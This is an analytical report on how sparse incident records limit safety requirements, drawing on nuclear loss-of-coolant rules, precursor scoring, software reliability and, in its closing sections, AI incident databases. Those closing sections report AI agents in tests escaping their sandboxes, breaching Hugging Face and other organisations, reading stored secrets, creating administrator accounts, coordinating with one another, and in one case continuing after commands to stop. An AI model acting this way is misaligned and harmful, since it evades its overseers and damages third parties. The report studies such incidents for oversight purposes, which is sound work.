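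The proposed replacement sets capital at 12 percent of the first $1 billion of a measure of business volume, 15 percent of the next $29 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that. A bank with a volume of $10 billion would need 0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 9, or $1.47 billion. The formula still uses loss data, since the agencies reduced the weight of investment management and some other services by 70 percent because past losses there were much lower. The record was too short for estimating one bank's worst year in a thousand, but the agencies could use it to compare losses between kinds of business.

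### What breaks the formulas

Incidents that share a cause, like the outages at the Japanese plants hit by the 2011 earthquake, provide less evidence than the same number of independent incidents. Neighboring river gauges often record the same storm. If *n* records fall into groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation within a group, the effective number of independent records is about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Sixty records in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 24 independent records. At 95 percent confidence, the largest of 24 independent records covers at least 88 percent of future events, compared with 95 percent for the largest of 60.

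Unreported incidents make rates look too low. If only half of all events reach the record, the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 6/*n*, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 60,000 reactor-years. Small accidents often go unreported, so Wheatley and colleagues left out those below $20 million when fitting their curve. Reporting also varies by region. They found official severity ratings for 74 percent of the events in Western Europe but only 20 percent of those in North America. Missing small incidents makes the typical demand look larger than it is, so a response minimum based on the remaining ones may be higher than needed. When companies hide serious incidents, the minimum may be too low.

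Converting a count of incidents into a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of reactors operating. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports 0.55 nuclear incidents a year in the industry's early decades, 3.6 between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two since. Wheatley and colleagues divide by the number of reactors operating and find that the rate fell from the 1970s onward. The data sets differ, but much of the apparent increase could come from growth in the number of reactors. A claim about the share of incidents a minimum would cover is safer here, because Wilks's method needs only the records of what each incident required.

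Technology also changes while the record accumulates. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a current rate of 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor-year above $20 million, while the average since 1990 is 0.0034. An average since 1970 overstates the current rate even more because it includes the more accident-prone early years. Dropping the old data reduces this bias but leaves fewer events. For accident costs, they kept 59 of the 103 accidents above the threshold because the distribution changed around 1980, and the smaller sample widens the error in α by about a third. No statistical rule removes this trade-off, so someone has to judge whether old plants are similar enough to new ones for their data to be included.

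### Software and very low failure rates

Software is a hard case because the required failure rates are extremely low and the product keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The figure is defensible because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

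Testing cannot show that software meets this requirement. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing as:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, they would need three billion failure-free hours, by the rule of three.

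Fixing faults helps less and less. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of time between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testers first find the faults that show up often, so those that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would start counting again after each fix.

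Other evidence adds only a little confidence. If all *n* products built with a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92 percent, far below the confidence an airliner needs. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Running several versions written by separate teams improves reliability, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently, because inputs that are difficult for one team are often difficult for the others.

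Littlewood and Strigini conclude that testing can leave an engineer with very high confidence only if the engineer had it beforehand. To accept a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an engineer must essentially have believed that figure before the test. Adding margin, the usual remedy, is also less useful for software. A thicker beam withstands a heavier load, but software failures come from particular combinations of inputs, and there is often no quantity to increase to prevent them.

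Running many identical copies can accumulate exposure faster. If 100,000 copies run continuously, they reach a billion hours in about 14 months. This works only if the copies stay the same, their users report failures, and the new use resembles the old. The evidence also comes too late to justify the first release.

### Minimum records by type of claim

The entries below use 95 percent confidence unless the table says otherwise.

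| Claim | Minimum record | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A demand of this size can occur | One well-documented incident | The same conditions can arise again |
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 per unit of exposure | 30,000 units with no event, or 47,000 with one | Known exposure, complete reporting, constant rate |
| The rate is known to within a factor of two (90 percent confidence) | About 10 events | Known exposure, complete reporting, independent events, constant rate |
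| The minimum covers 90 percent of events | 29 records, using the largest | Independent incidents, demand measured in each, future events like past ones |
| The minimum covers 95 percent of events | 59 records, using the largest, or 93 using the second largest | Independent incidents, demand measured in each, future events like past ones |
| The size of a 100-year event (rule of thumb) | About 500 station-years | Similar sites, a suitable curve |
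| The size of a 10,000-year event (rule of thumb) | Site measurements plus physical traces of ancient events | Stable conditions over thousands of years |
| The largest event possible | No number of incidents is enough | A known physical limit |
| Software fails less than once in a billion hours | Three billion hours without failure | Unchanged software, representative use |

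## What is done when there are too few accidents

When US regulators decided how quickly a power reactor must be able to replace lost cooling water, no large pipe in a reactor's cooling system had ever broken. By the rule of three, showing that such breaks happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without one. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000. Regulators with this little data can assume an accident and require plants to be designed for it, score past incidents by how close they came to an accident, use the records of similar plants, or ask experts for an estimate, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done all four.

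### Assuming that the largest pipe breaks

The Atomic Energy Commission began licensing power reactors before there were serious accidents to learn from. Its staff picked the worst accident they considered realistic and asked designers to show that the public would be safe if it happened. For the cooling system, this was a sudden break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. They also assumed that outside power and the most important single pump, valve or generator failed at the same time. They did not factor in how often this might happen. The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025) describes the approach as presuming a rupture "without regard to cause".

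A rough calculation for a reactor of 2,700 megawatts shows what the assumption demands. Real analyses simulate the whole system second by second.

- Leak: the cooling system holds about 200 metric tons of water. A 30-inch pipe with both broken ends open leaves a hole of 0.91 square meters. If 10 metric tons a second escape through each square meter, the water is gone in about 22 seconds.
- Heating: half a minute after shutdown, decay heat is about 4 percent of full power. The original method adds 20 percent for uncertainty, which gives 130 megawatts. The fuel and its metal tubes, called cladding, take about 36 megajoules to warm by 1°C, so without cooling they heat up by about 6.5°F a second. Rods with twice the average power heat up by 13°F a second. If their cladding starts at 1,400°F, it reaches 2,200°F in about a minute.
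- Refilling: if it takes 15,000 gallons to fill the vessel to the top of the fuel, doing so in a minute takes 15,000 gallons a minute.

The regulation limits the cladding to 2,200°F. Near that temperature the metal reacts quickly with steam, which releases more heat and makes the cladding brittle, so it could shatter when cold water arrives. The commission adopted this limit at the end of 1973, along with one on how much of the cladding may oxidize. It relied on laboratory tests in which researchers crushed rings cut from oxidized tubes. The NRC (2025) turned down a petition to replace both limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that burst, 1 percent in a small break and 10 percent in a large one.

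A pump that delivers 4,000 gallons a minute would need almost four minutes to fill the vessel, and it cannot start until a diesel generator is running. Designers therefore added accumulators, which are tanks of water under gas pressure that empty into the system automatically when its pressure falls. If a plant has four 7,000-gallon tanks and one spills its water through the broken pipe, 21,000 gallons remain. Escaping steam carries some of that away too, so the margin over the 15,000 gallons needed to fill the vessel is less than 6,000.

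Once water covers the core, decay heat boils off only about 12,000 gallons in the first half hour. Plants store 300,000 gallons or more because the pumps must also replace the water that runs out of the break, so the assumed break largely determines how much water a plant stores. When the tank runs low, the pumps draw the spilled water back from the containment floor. Decay heat leaves only about a minute to refill the vessel, and together with the assumed break it sets the requirements for the accumulators, the pumps and the ten-second start of the diesels.

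Assuming that an accident happens does not show how the reactor would respond. Early tests on a scaled-down core suggested that the injected water might flow straight out through the broken pipe. The commission at first withheld the results, opponents of nuclear power used the uncertainty to delay dozens of licenses, and the hearings of 1972 followed. One older reactor, Indian Point 1, closed because bringing it up to the new standard was nearly impossible.

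### Three Mile Island

In late 1971 the commission's staff estimated the chance of major core damage at one in 100 million per reactor-year. On March 28, 1979, about half the core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after a leak through a hole of little more than one square inch, less than a thousandth the size of the assumed double-ended break.

The accident began when the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Over the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps had started automatically within minutes and were delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute, about three times the average leak. The operators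 shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute, because a gauge showed the water level rising and their training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system. The level at the gauge was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water toward it. Nobody closed the backup valve for more than two hours.

The plant had enough emergency water, and a larger tank would have made no difference. The design calculation did not account for what operators must do during a small leak. A large break is over in minutes and the equipment responds automatically, but a small leak can last for hours, during which operators may misread their instruments. It can also keep the pressure too high for the accumulators and the largest pumps, which are sized for a large break, to inject water. After the accident, the NRC added requirements for operator training.

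The assumption still protected the public, because the containment building, designed for the pressure of a large break, held. The NRC puts the highest whole-body dose at about 0.1 rem, compared with the 25 rem it uses as a reference value when it judges reactor sites. Designing for an extreme event worked better for the containment than for cooling. A building strong enough for a large break can also withstand smaller accidents, but cooling the reactor during a small leak takes different equipment and decisions.

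### Scoring near misses

In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency pumps because a gauge misled them. The reactor was at only 9 percent power and someone noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. Nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979 to find such incidents in the reports that plants must file.

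If an event could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An incident generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The NRC classes a precursor as important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000.

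South Texas Unit 1 lost outside power on July 24, 2024. The reactor shut down, and the diesel generators and emergency feedwater pumps started. The event's score, the estimated probability that it would lead to core damage, was 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000. The calculation gives the power loss a probability of one because it happened, so the score depends only on the further failures needed to damage the core. For example, if the diesels had one chance in 2,000 of all failing, and the plant then had one chance in 125 of losing its remaining cooling before power returned, the score would be 4 × 10⁻⁶. The score for a broken diesel also depends on how long the fault lasts. If the fault raises the frequency of core damage from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year and goes unnoticed for 93 days, the score is the increase multiplied by the time, 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 93/365, or about 1 × 10⁻⁵.

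Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports ten precursors for 2024. Plants had filed 165 reports, and analysts studied 24 in detail. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Over the decade from 2015 through 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. (The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has since appeared.)

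The meaning of such counts has been disputed from the start. In 1982 analysts at Oak Ridge added up the scores of incidents from 1969 through 1979, divided by the reactor-years, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That was more than 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's median estimate of about one per 20,000 reactor-years. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the analysts had given too little credit to operators' ability to recover, and that the true figure was much lower. Much of the estimate did rest on Three Mile Island, since that one accident in about 430 reactor-years gives a rate of 2.3 per 1,000.

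Adding scores can also count the same risk twice. Suppose a diesel generator is broken all summer and the grid fails in August. The broken generator gets a score for the chance that the grid will fail, and the grid failure then gets another.

Counting incidents instead of adding their scores creates a different problem because it gives every incident the same weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a yearly list of this kind, with near misses drawn from incidents that led the NRC to send special inspection teams. By Hunter's figures, two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the decade's total risk. On average, each of the two carried as much risk as 67 of the others combined.

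The threshold affects the count as well. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut outside power to half of the safety equipment, and analysts scored the event at 6 × 10⁻⁶. It did not count as a precursor, although it scored higher than the power loss at South Texas. For events that could start an accident, the threshold is higher at plants where a common type of shutdown, which removes the normal means of cooling, is riskier. At Waterford it was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The rule keeps routine shutdowns off the list but makes counts from different plants hard to compare.

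Hunter's conclusion that plants are managing their risk effectively rests on the absence of rising trends, which is weak evidence for it. If the 74 precursors had split into 30 in the first five years and 44 in the last five, a rise of nearly half, an ordinary test would still not have found a significant difference. The trend test for diesels also found nothing significant, even though the last three years had 16 diesel precursors, tying the highest count for any three-year period.

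The more basic weakness is that every score comes from a model of how the plant can fail. If the model does not include operators turning off pumps they need, an incident like the one at Davis-Besse gets a low score. Precursors are therefore least informative about failures that nobody has thought of, although they supply far more data than accidents do.

### Borrowing from other plants

If a plant has never lost outside power, analysts can use the records of plants that have to estimate how often it will. The standard way to combine those records with the plant's own is Bayesian updating, which starts from an estimate based on other evidence, called the prior, and adjusts it as the plant's own record grows. The NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6823, 2003) describes the method.

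The analyst again assumes that the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, and describes the uncertain rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They act like α events already seen in β years. After *x* events in *t* more years, the best estimate of the rate is:

(α + *x*) / (β + *t*)

Suppose that sites lose outside power an average of 0.1 times a year, and that the true rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A gamma distribution with α = 2 and β = 20 years fits both figures. A site that has run for 20 years without a loss gets an estimate of (2 + 0)/(20 + 20), or 0.05 a year, half the industry average. The 90 percent range is 0.009 to 0.12. The site's own record alone would show only that the rate is probably below 0.15.

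The result depends on how similar the analyst believes the sites are. If the analyst treats the other sites as irrelevant, the estimate uses only the site's own record, added to a conventional starting point of half an event in zero years. If the analyst treats all sites as identical, the estimate uses the whole record of 64 losses in about 560 site-years, or 0.114 losses per site-year.

| Assumption about other sites | Prior events and years | Estimate after 20 years without a loss | Estimate after one loss in year 21 |
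|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.5 in 0 | 0.025 | 0.071 |
| Similar, with some variation | 2 in 20 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Identical | 64 in 560 | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of two until the site loses power once, after which they nearly agree. If the analyst treats the sites as identical, the site's own experience hardly changes the estimate.

Pooling gives misleading estimates when the sites differ. Because two Florida sites had most of the grid losses before 1986, a national average would have been about three times too high for most sites and far too low for those two. An analyst can model such differences as a spread between sites, but has to estimate that spread from the same short records.

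Borrowing data from other plants also fails when no plant has had the event. If zero events are counted as half an event, 20,000 reactor-years without a large pipe break give an estimated frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. That estimate comes almost entirely from the half-event convention, and it would keep falling as reactors run without a break, whatever the condition of their pipes.

### Asking experts how often pipes break

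In 2002 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to let plants design for something smaller than a break of the largest pipe. It argued that almost everyone considered such a break incredible, and that preparing for it took attention away from more likely accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island supports the second point. To choose a smaller break, the NRC needed to know how often pipes of each size fail, so it asked a panel of 12 specialists. Their estimates appeared in 2008 as NUREG-1829, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies through the Elicitation Process*.

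Some panel members first calculated failure frequencies for a few well-studied pipes, such as the 30-inch hot leg that carries water out of a pressurized water reactor. In private interviews, each panelist then estimated how much more or less likely other failures were than these base cases, giving a low, a middle and a high value. Because experts tend to be overconfident, the NRC staff widened the ranges that seemed too narrow, then combined the answers.

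The panelists' estimates differed widely. For breaks more than 14 inches across in a pressurized water reactor, the combined median was about one in 100 million per reactor-year, and the 95th percentile was roughly 50 times higher. The method of combining the estimates can matter almost as much. If 11 panelists estimate 10⁻⁸ and one estimates 10⁻⁵, the ordinary average is 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, almost all of which comes from the one high estimate. The geometric mean, which the staff used for the main results, is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the high estimate has little effect on it. The two averages differ by a factor of almost 50, and there have been no such pipe failures to show which is closer to the true frequency.

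The NRC started with the pipe size at which the 95th percentile of the panel's estimates reached one break in 100,000 reactor-years. For pressurized water reactors, this gave a diameter between 6 and 10 inches. The panel had considered only pipes that fail because their material degrades. The staff studied earthquakes, dropped loads and stuck valves separately, and judged that none of them required a larger size. They still rounded up to the largest pipe attached to the main loop, which usually has an inside diameter of 10.1 to 11.2 inches, and called this the transition break size. At 11.2 inches, its area is 99 square inches, compared with 1,414 for both ends of a 30-inch pipe. By the rough calculation above, a break of this size would empty the cooling system in about five minutes instead of 22 seconds.

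The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2016) describes the rule's history. The agency proposed it in November 2005. A year later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended against issuing it in that form, mainly because it wanted stronger assurance that plants could still cope with large breaks. The staff revised the rule, published a new proposal in 2009 and sent a final version to the Commission in December 2010. The Fukushima accident happened three months later, and the Commission set the rule aside for more urgent work. The agency dropped it in 2016. The rule would have been voluntary, and industry representatives had said they would not use it. Owners of boiling water reactors considered the cost of adopting it too uncertain to weigh against the benefit.

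The NRC revived the idea in its July 2026 proposal, this time because owners want to use fuel with more uranium-235 and leave it in the reactor longer. When a rod of this fuel bursts, fragments can spill into the cooling system. Under the old assumptions, many plants might be unable to show that this won't happen in a large break. For breaks above the transition size, the proposal would let owners use realistic assumptions, leave out the simultaneous loss of outside power and the extra equipment failure, and count on equipment that does not meet the highest safety standard. They would still have to show that the core can be cooled after a break of the largest pipe. Owners could use the added margin to start diesels more slowly or run the reactor at higher power. The NRC acknowledges that higher power could raise the overall risk, and would require any increase in risk to be small.

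Before reusing estimates that were almost 20 years old, the NRC checked them. Staff reran four of the original base cases with a newer computer model of cracking, and the results were similar or lower. They compared pipe damage since 2005 with damage from 1970 through 2004 and estimated a lower frequency of large breaks in the later period. They also interviewed experts again, but only two were from outside the agency, and both had been on the original panel. The first two checks are stronger evidence, though neither could include a large break, because the only ruptures on record were in pipes less than 2 inches across. Staff still had to model the step from a cracked weld to a severed pipe.

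The panel's estimates also depend on plants continuing to examine welds at the traditional intervals, which the industry is working to lengthen. The proposal would therefore require owners who adopt the smaller break to inspect a sample of welds in the larger pipes. It would not automatically apply the transition size to newer designs, such as the AP1000, which the panel did not consider.

### How easily later evidence can correct each one

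The four substitutes differ in what it takes to change a number once someone has relied on it.

| Substitute | What changes the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | Each further year or event | One loss raises the estimate from 0.050 to 0.073 |
| Precursor score | New facts about the incident, or a better model | Sequoyah, 2023 |
| Expert estimate | A new panel, or a check against experience | The NRC's recheck, 16 years after publication |
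| Assumed accident | A new rule | Petition in 2002, proposals in 2005, 2009 and 2026 |

When a diesel failed at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, the NRC's inspectors first treated the failure as a significant violation, then found that the owner had not caused it through poor performance. A program that counted only violations would have dropped the case. The precursor analysts scored it separately, at 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, and kept both on the list of precursors.

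Pooled rates are the easiest to correct because a formula sets how much each new event counts, and nobody has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. TEPCO had no such rule for revising its design tsunami height. But a rate that rises after an event also falls during years without one, and for a rare event that is nearly every year. A plant that reduced its protection as the estimate fell would be least prepared just before the next event.

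When a rule requires a plant to withstand an assumed pipe break, no amount of good experience with pipes reduces the water the plant must be able to inject, because the requirement does not depend on how likely the break is. Plants therefore kept their accumulators and containments through decades when the staff thought a meltdown nearly impossible. The calculation also took no account of evidence about small leaks until a core had melted.

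Errors in the experts' pipe estimates may be expensive to correct if they are found late. If an owner raises a reactor's power based on the smaller break, and inspectors later find unexpected cracks in the main pipes, the plant may need larger accumulators or may have to reduce its output. Under an early NRC outline, *Risk-Informing Rules on Large Break Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, an owner would have had to restore compliance if new estimates invalidated the basis for its changes, and the NRC would not have had to justify the cost under its backfit rule.

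## What the record of AI incidents contains

The NRC's analysts can score near misses because US nuclear plants must report them. AI has no comparable source. In late 2026 the evidence consisted of two public databases with thousands of entries and a few detailed reports by developers, testers and victims. The databases almost never record how long an incident took to detect or stop. The detailed reports cover only a handful of cases, mostly from safety tests, but the best give times to the minute. Most of these cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer, for example by running programs or opening websites.

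### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number was 1828.

The AI Incident Database began with incidents that the popular or research press had covered. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts this with US aviation, where the law requires companies to report incidents, and describes the database's entries as "public incidents" rather than all known ones. Lawmakers have since set some reporting deadlines for AI developers. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, found that nobody had yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale.

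What the editors choose to research also affects the record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents the editors added from May through July 2026. Fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had looked closely at its election coverage and then worked backward through older reports. One entry in the batch is dated January 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

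Few entries resemble the accidents that a response minimum for AI agents would address. The largest groups in the batch were scams and impersonation (27 incidents) and political influence (25). Atherton put 11 incidents under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In at least six of those 11, people had used an AI system to do harm or tricked one into doing it.

The database classifies incidents mainly by the harm and its cause. Two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, independently classify each incident and rate the severity of its harm, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Under another scheme, from MIT, software labels each incident by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. An early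 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put only 2 percent of incidents before deployment. If that share still held, about 37 of the 1,828 incidents would be pre-deployment cases, which include breaches during a developer's own tests.

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* include a chart of "Reporting Lag", the time between an incident and the first published report of it, but no chart of detection time, time to containment or exposure. Reporting lag is the closest of the charted measures to a response time, but an intrusion that began on July 11 and that the victim announced on July 16 has a lag of five days whether the victim stopped it after an hour or after four days. One entry from February 2026 concerns an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite her commands to stop. Anyone designing a stop control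 would want to know how long the agent kept going, but the database does not tabulate this.

The editors have tried to get such details from the companies involved by tagging official responses to incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyzed all 962 incidents then in the database and their 4,743 associated reports, and found very few official responses. It treats the media reports as a limited source on the incidents themselves and uses them to study how society reacts.

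### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, nearly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the entries come from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then writes a summary and labels the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the system's task and sometimes its degree of autonomy. The entries have no field for detection, containment or exposure.

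The total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. Of the 17 newest entries in mid-September, eight were hazards, and three of those covered statements that Anthropic's chief executive made over one weekend about the risks and pace of AI development. One of the nine incident entries, dated September 14, combined breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that had happened months earlier. The number and dates of entries are therefore not reliable measures of how many incidents occurred or when.

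The monitor offers one denominator, since it charts incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD notes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. But news coverage is a poor substitute for exposure. If people used AI agents ten times as much while incidents and AI news both doubled, the share would stay the same, but the number of incidents per agent-hour would fall by 80 percent.

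### The best-documented cases of 2026

Most of the usable times come from the organizations involved. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for the safety group Redwood Research.

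Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Google and Meta also had breaches during tests. Separately, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

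The newest case came to light in November. According to the AI Incident Database, agents interacted with the website and staff of Epoch AI, a research organization, in three events in late October, attempting to exploit the website and impersonating staff. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, was running the agents, and the first event happened without Epoch's approval or notice. Trajectory identified the agents as publicly available models, so this case is closer to ordinary use than most of the others, though Epoch had not independently verified which models were used.

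In the table, a dash marks a missing time. The UK tests are those of the government's AI Security Institute.

| Case | First unauthorized action | Detection | Containment | Disclosure | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April | – | – | July 30 | 3 organizations, 15 systems |
| Services Australia portal | June 18 | August | – | September 10, to the government | One portal |
| OpenAI's package server | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 | August | 2 unauthorized administrator accounts |
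| Hugging Face | July 8 | By July 13 (Hugging Face), July 20 (OpenAI) | July 13 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | About 1,200 agents in contact, 700 in the attack |
| OpenAI's research infrastructure | July 9 | July 19 | July 20 | August | 956 stored secrets read |
| UK tests | July 25 | – | Activity ended July 28 | By August 5 | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Epoch AI website | Late October | – | – | November 15 | 3 events |

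### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They first reached the internet at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC). At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, they obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands there. They were still copying source code early on Monday. Hugging Face cut off their access that day, according to Dubach, who compares the companies' accounts on his website.

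Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions. Dubach sums the daily totals to get 17,613, an average of about 150 an hour over five days. The agents gained root access on at least one production machine, ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues report that within a few hours of the first message on a shared board, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part.

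The breach also had precursors at the same company, often on the same package server, which supplied software to the agents. An agent posted the first message there on May 12, and around May 26 an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to a cyber test but advised that the test could continue. After the server failed late on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline on July 5. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

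Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June and July events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The operators at Three Mile Island had no clear warning from Davis-Besse, whereas OpenAI's staff had investigated the June and July events within days. However, the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized the significance of the messages between agents.

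### How long containment took

Time to containment runs from the first unauthorized action to the point at which the system can take no more of them. OpenAI's timeline is detailed enough to calculate it, but the answer depends on which action and which endpoint one chooses:

| From | To | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face, July 11 | Hugging Face cuts off access, July 13 | 43 to 67 hours |
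| Agents reach the internet, July 8 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, July 19 | 11.7 days |
| Agents reach the internet, July 8 | OpenAI shuts down the last known copy of the research model's family, July 29 | About 21 days |
| Agents first reach the internet through the package server, May 26 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, July 19 | 54 days |

The shortest figure measures how fast the victim defended itself, but the agents could still attack someone else. The 11.7-day interval fits the definition best for this breach, because OpenAI had stopped the earlier activity by taking the server offline, if only briefly. A regulator who wanted to know how long it takes to stop agents after someone notices them would need another interval, and the record has a good example.

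On July 19 at 12:03, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research infrastructure. Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 14:43, took full control of a host machine at 15:59, and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and deleted the account at 00:55 on July 20. Early that morning they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. These times and counts are the closest equivalent in the AI record to a fire crew's hose time and flow rate.

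The two companies' records do not agree exactly. Dubach dates the first action recovered by Hugging Face to 02:28 on July 9, a day after the agents reached the internet by OpenAI's account. That gap is plausible because a victim's logs show only what reached the victim. He puts the first recovered command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 that day, while OpenAI puts its first confirmed command of that kind at 11:34. The two records may refer to different machines, but a difference of seven and a half hours would matter to a rule that allowed only a few hours for a response.

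### A case with a denominator

The total number of agents in the Hugging Face breach is known only roughly. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000 to 50,000, the 1,200 on the message board were between 2 and 6 percent of them. However, the agents influenced one another, and most of those that looked for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so the 1,200 are statistically much closer to one event than to 1,200 independent ones.

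Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provide a better denominator. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between July 25 and 28. The institute found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against what were in practice real people and organizations. These actions failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

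The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. Dividing 19 by 122 would count some runs more than once and give almost 16 percent. The formula used for the 106 aircraft accidents gives a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14 percent for the share of runs affected. This interval is probably too narrow, because all the runs used one of only two challenges. If each challenge had 61 runs and the correlation between runs of the same challenge was just 0.05, the 122 runs would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 3 and 23 percent.

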